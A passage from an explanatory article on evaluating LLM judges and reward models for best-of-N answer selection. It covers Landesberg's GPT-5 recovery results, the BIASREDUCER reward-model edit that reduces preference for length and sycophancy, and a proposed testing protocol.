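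Landesberg tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. For each prompt, GPT-5 scored four answers from Llama models from 0 to 100. Landesberg took the dataset's reference scores as given. GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within prompts, after subtracting each prompt's average. Differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing among answers to one prompt, made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores.

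The most direct measure of a judge's usefulness is recovery:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{quality of the judge's choice}-\text{quality of a random choice}}{\text{quality of the best choice}-\text{quality of a random choice}},$$

with each quality averaged over prompts. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%, so selection lost nearly four-fifths of the possible gain. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, where guessing among four would give about 25%.

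Ties caused part of the loss, as GPT-5 used only about 20 different marks and gave both answers the same mark in 67% of comparisons. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, asking it to compare the two answers directly cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%, although 500 easy pairs inflated both recovery figures. But in a stricter best-of-4 test, where every candidate was compared with every other under a fixed budget, direct comparison did worse than separate scores. Reward models seldom produce exact ties, but pooled correlations can be even more misleading for them, because comparison data leave each prompt's baseline score arbitrary.

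The choice of candidates also affects the result. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer for each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at telling similar answers apart. In a pilot with four samples from a single model, which is closer to ordinary best-of-N selection, the overall correlation was 0.70 but recovery was only 2.2%. The pilot had 24 prompts, so the recovery figure is only a rough estimate.

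Within-prompt correlation is a better guide than overall correlation, but it can't replace measuring recovery. In a comparison of five judges, Claude Sonnet 4 had a lower within-prompt correlation than GPT-4.1-mini (0.42 against 0.47) but higher recovery (47.7% against 43.6%).

### BiasReducer: testing on the selected answers

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, examined the answers that selection returned, not only fixed pairs of answers. Their method edits a reward model's last layer to reduce its dependence on up to four of seven features, including length, confidence and sycophancy. It chooses the features separately for each dataset, without using that dataset's preference labels.

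The best-of-N test used one saved pool of candidate answers per prompt from each of two base models. The original and edited versions of a 7-billion-parameter reward model selected answers from the same pools. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the selected answers for quality from 1 to 10 and flagged unnecessary verbosity. Each table cell gives the original result, then the result after the edit.

| Base model | N | Quality | Needlessly verbose | Words |
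|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 4.84 → 4.97 | 65% → 55% | 246 → 221 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 4.82 → 4.85 | 64% → 55% | 253 → 220 |
| Qwen3-4B | 256 | 4.96 → 4.97 | 65% → 59% | 265 → 228 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16 | 4.16 → 4.39 | 70% → 57% | 263 → 225 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 | 4.54 → 4.58 | 72% → 57% | 263 → 218 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 256 | 4.43 → 4.49 | 74% → 62% | 267 → 225 |

The edit clearly reduced verbosity at every N, but quality hardly changed, especially at N = 64 and 256. The benefit had looked much larger on a fixed test of 1,000 pairs of Chatbot Arena answers, where the same reward model's accuracy rose from 20% to 56%. Liu and colleagues had kept only pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much formatting. A test like this includes only cases where weakening the preference for length helps, so it misses any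 harm.

The results for selected answers do not show whether the bias moved. Liu and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to flag unsupported confidence, but they report best-of-N results only for quality, verbosity and length. Quality is one overall rating, so gains in clarity or concision could mask a loss of factual accuracy.

### A testing protocol

A developer could combine the strengths of these studies as follows:

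1. Set aside prompts that played no part in building or tuning the correction. Include factual questions with known answers, some with a correct suggestion from the user and some with a wrong one.
2. Draw a pool of perhaps 1,024 candidates per prompt from each of two base models from different developers, and save the pools.
3. Score the same pools with the original and corrected reward models. Reusing the candidates makes the comparison more precise. If the two choices differ in correctness on 10% of 1,000 prompts, the 95% margin of error for the change in accuracy is about 2 points. With two separate sets of 1,000 prompts and accuracy near 50%, it would be about 4.4 points.
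4. Compare the selected answers at N = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256. For anything a program can measure, the whole pool gives the average without further sampling. With M candidates ranked from the lowest score to the highest, the one at rank $k$ is the best of N random candidates with probability $\binom{k-1}{N-1}/\binom{M}{N}$.
5. Report all the measures in the table below together, for each base model and each N.
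6. If accuracy falls, repeat the test with a weaker correction. If a weaker version improves accuracy, the original correction was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried useful information about which answers were right.
7. Read a sample of the prompts on which the two reward models chose different answers, looking for changes that the measures miss.

| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
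| Accuracy | Share of answers that are right, over all questions and over those the system answered |
| Expressed confidence | How sure the answers sound, and how often right answers sound surer than wrong ones |
| Length | Average number of words |
| Agreement | How often the answer adopts the user's suggestion, separately for right and wrong suggestions |
| Refusals | Share of prompts on which the system declines to answer or says "I don't know" |
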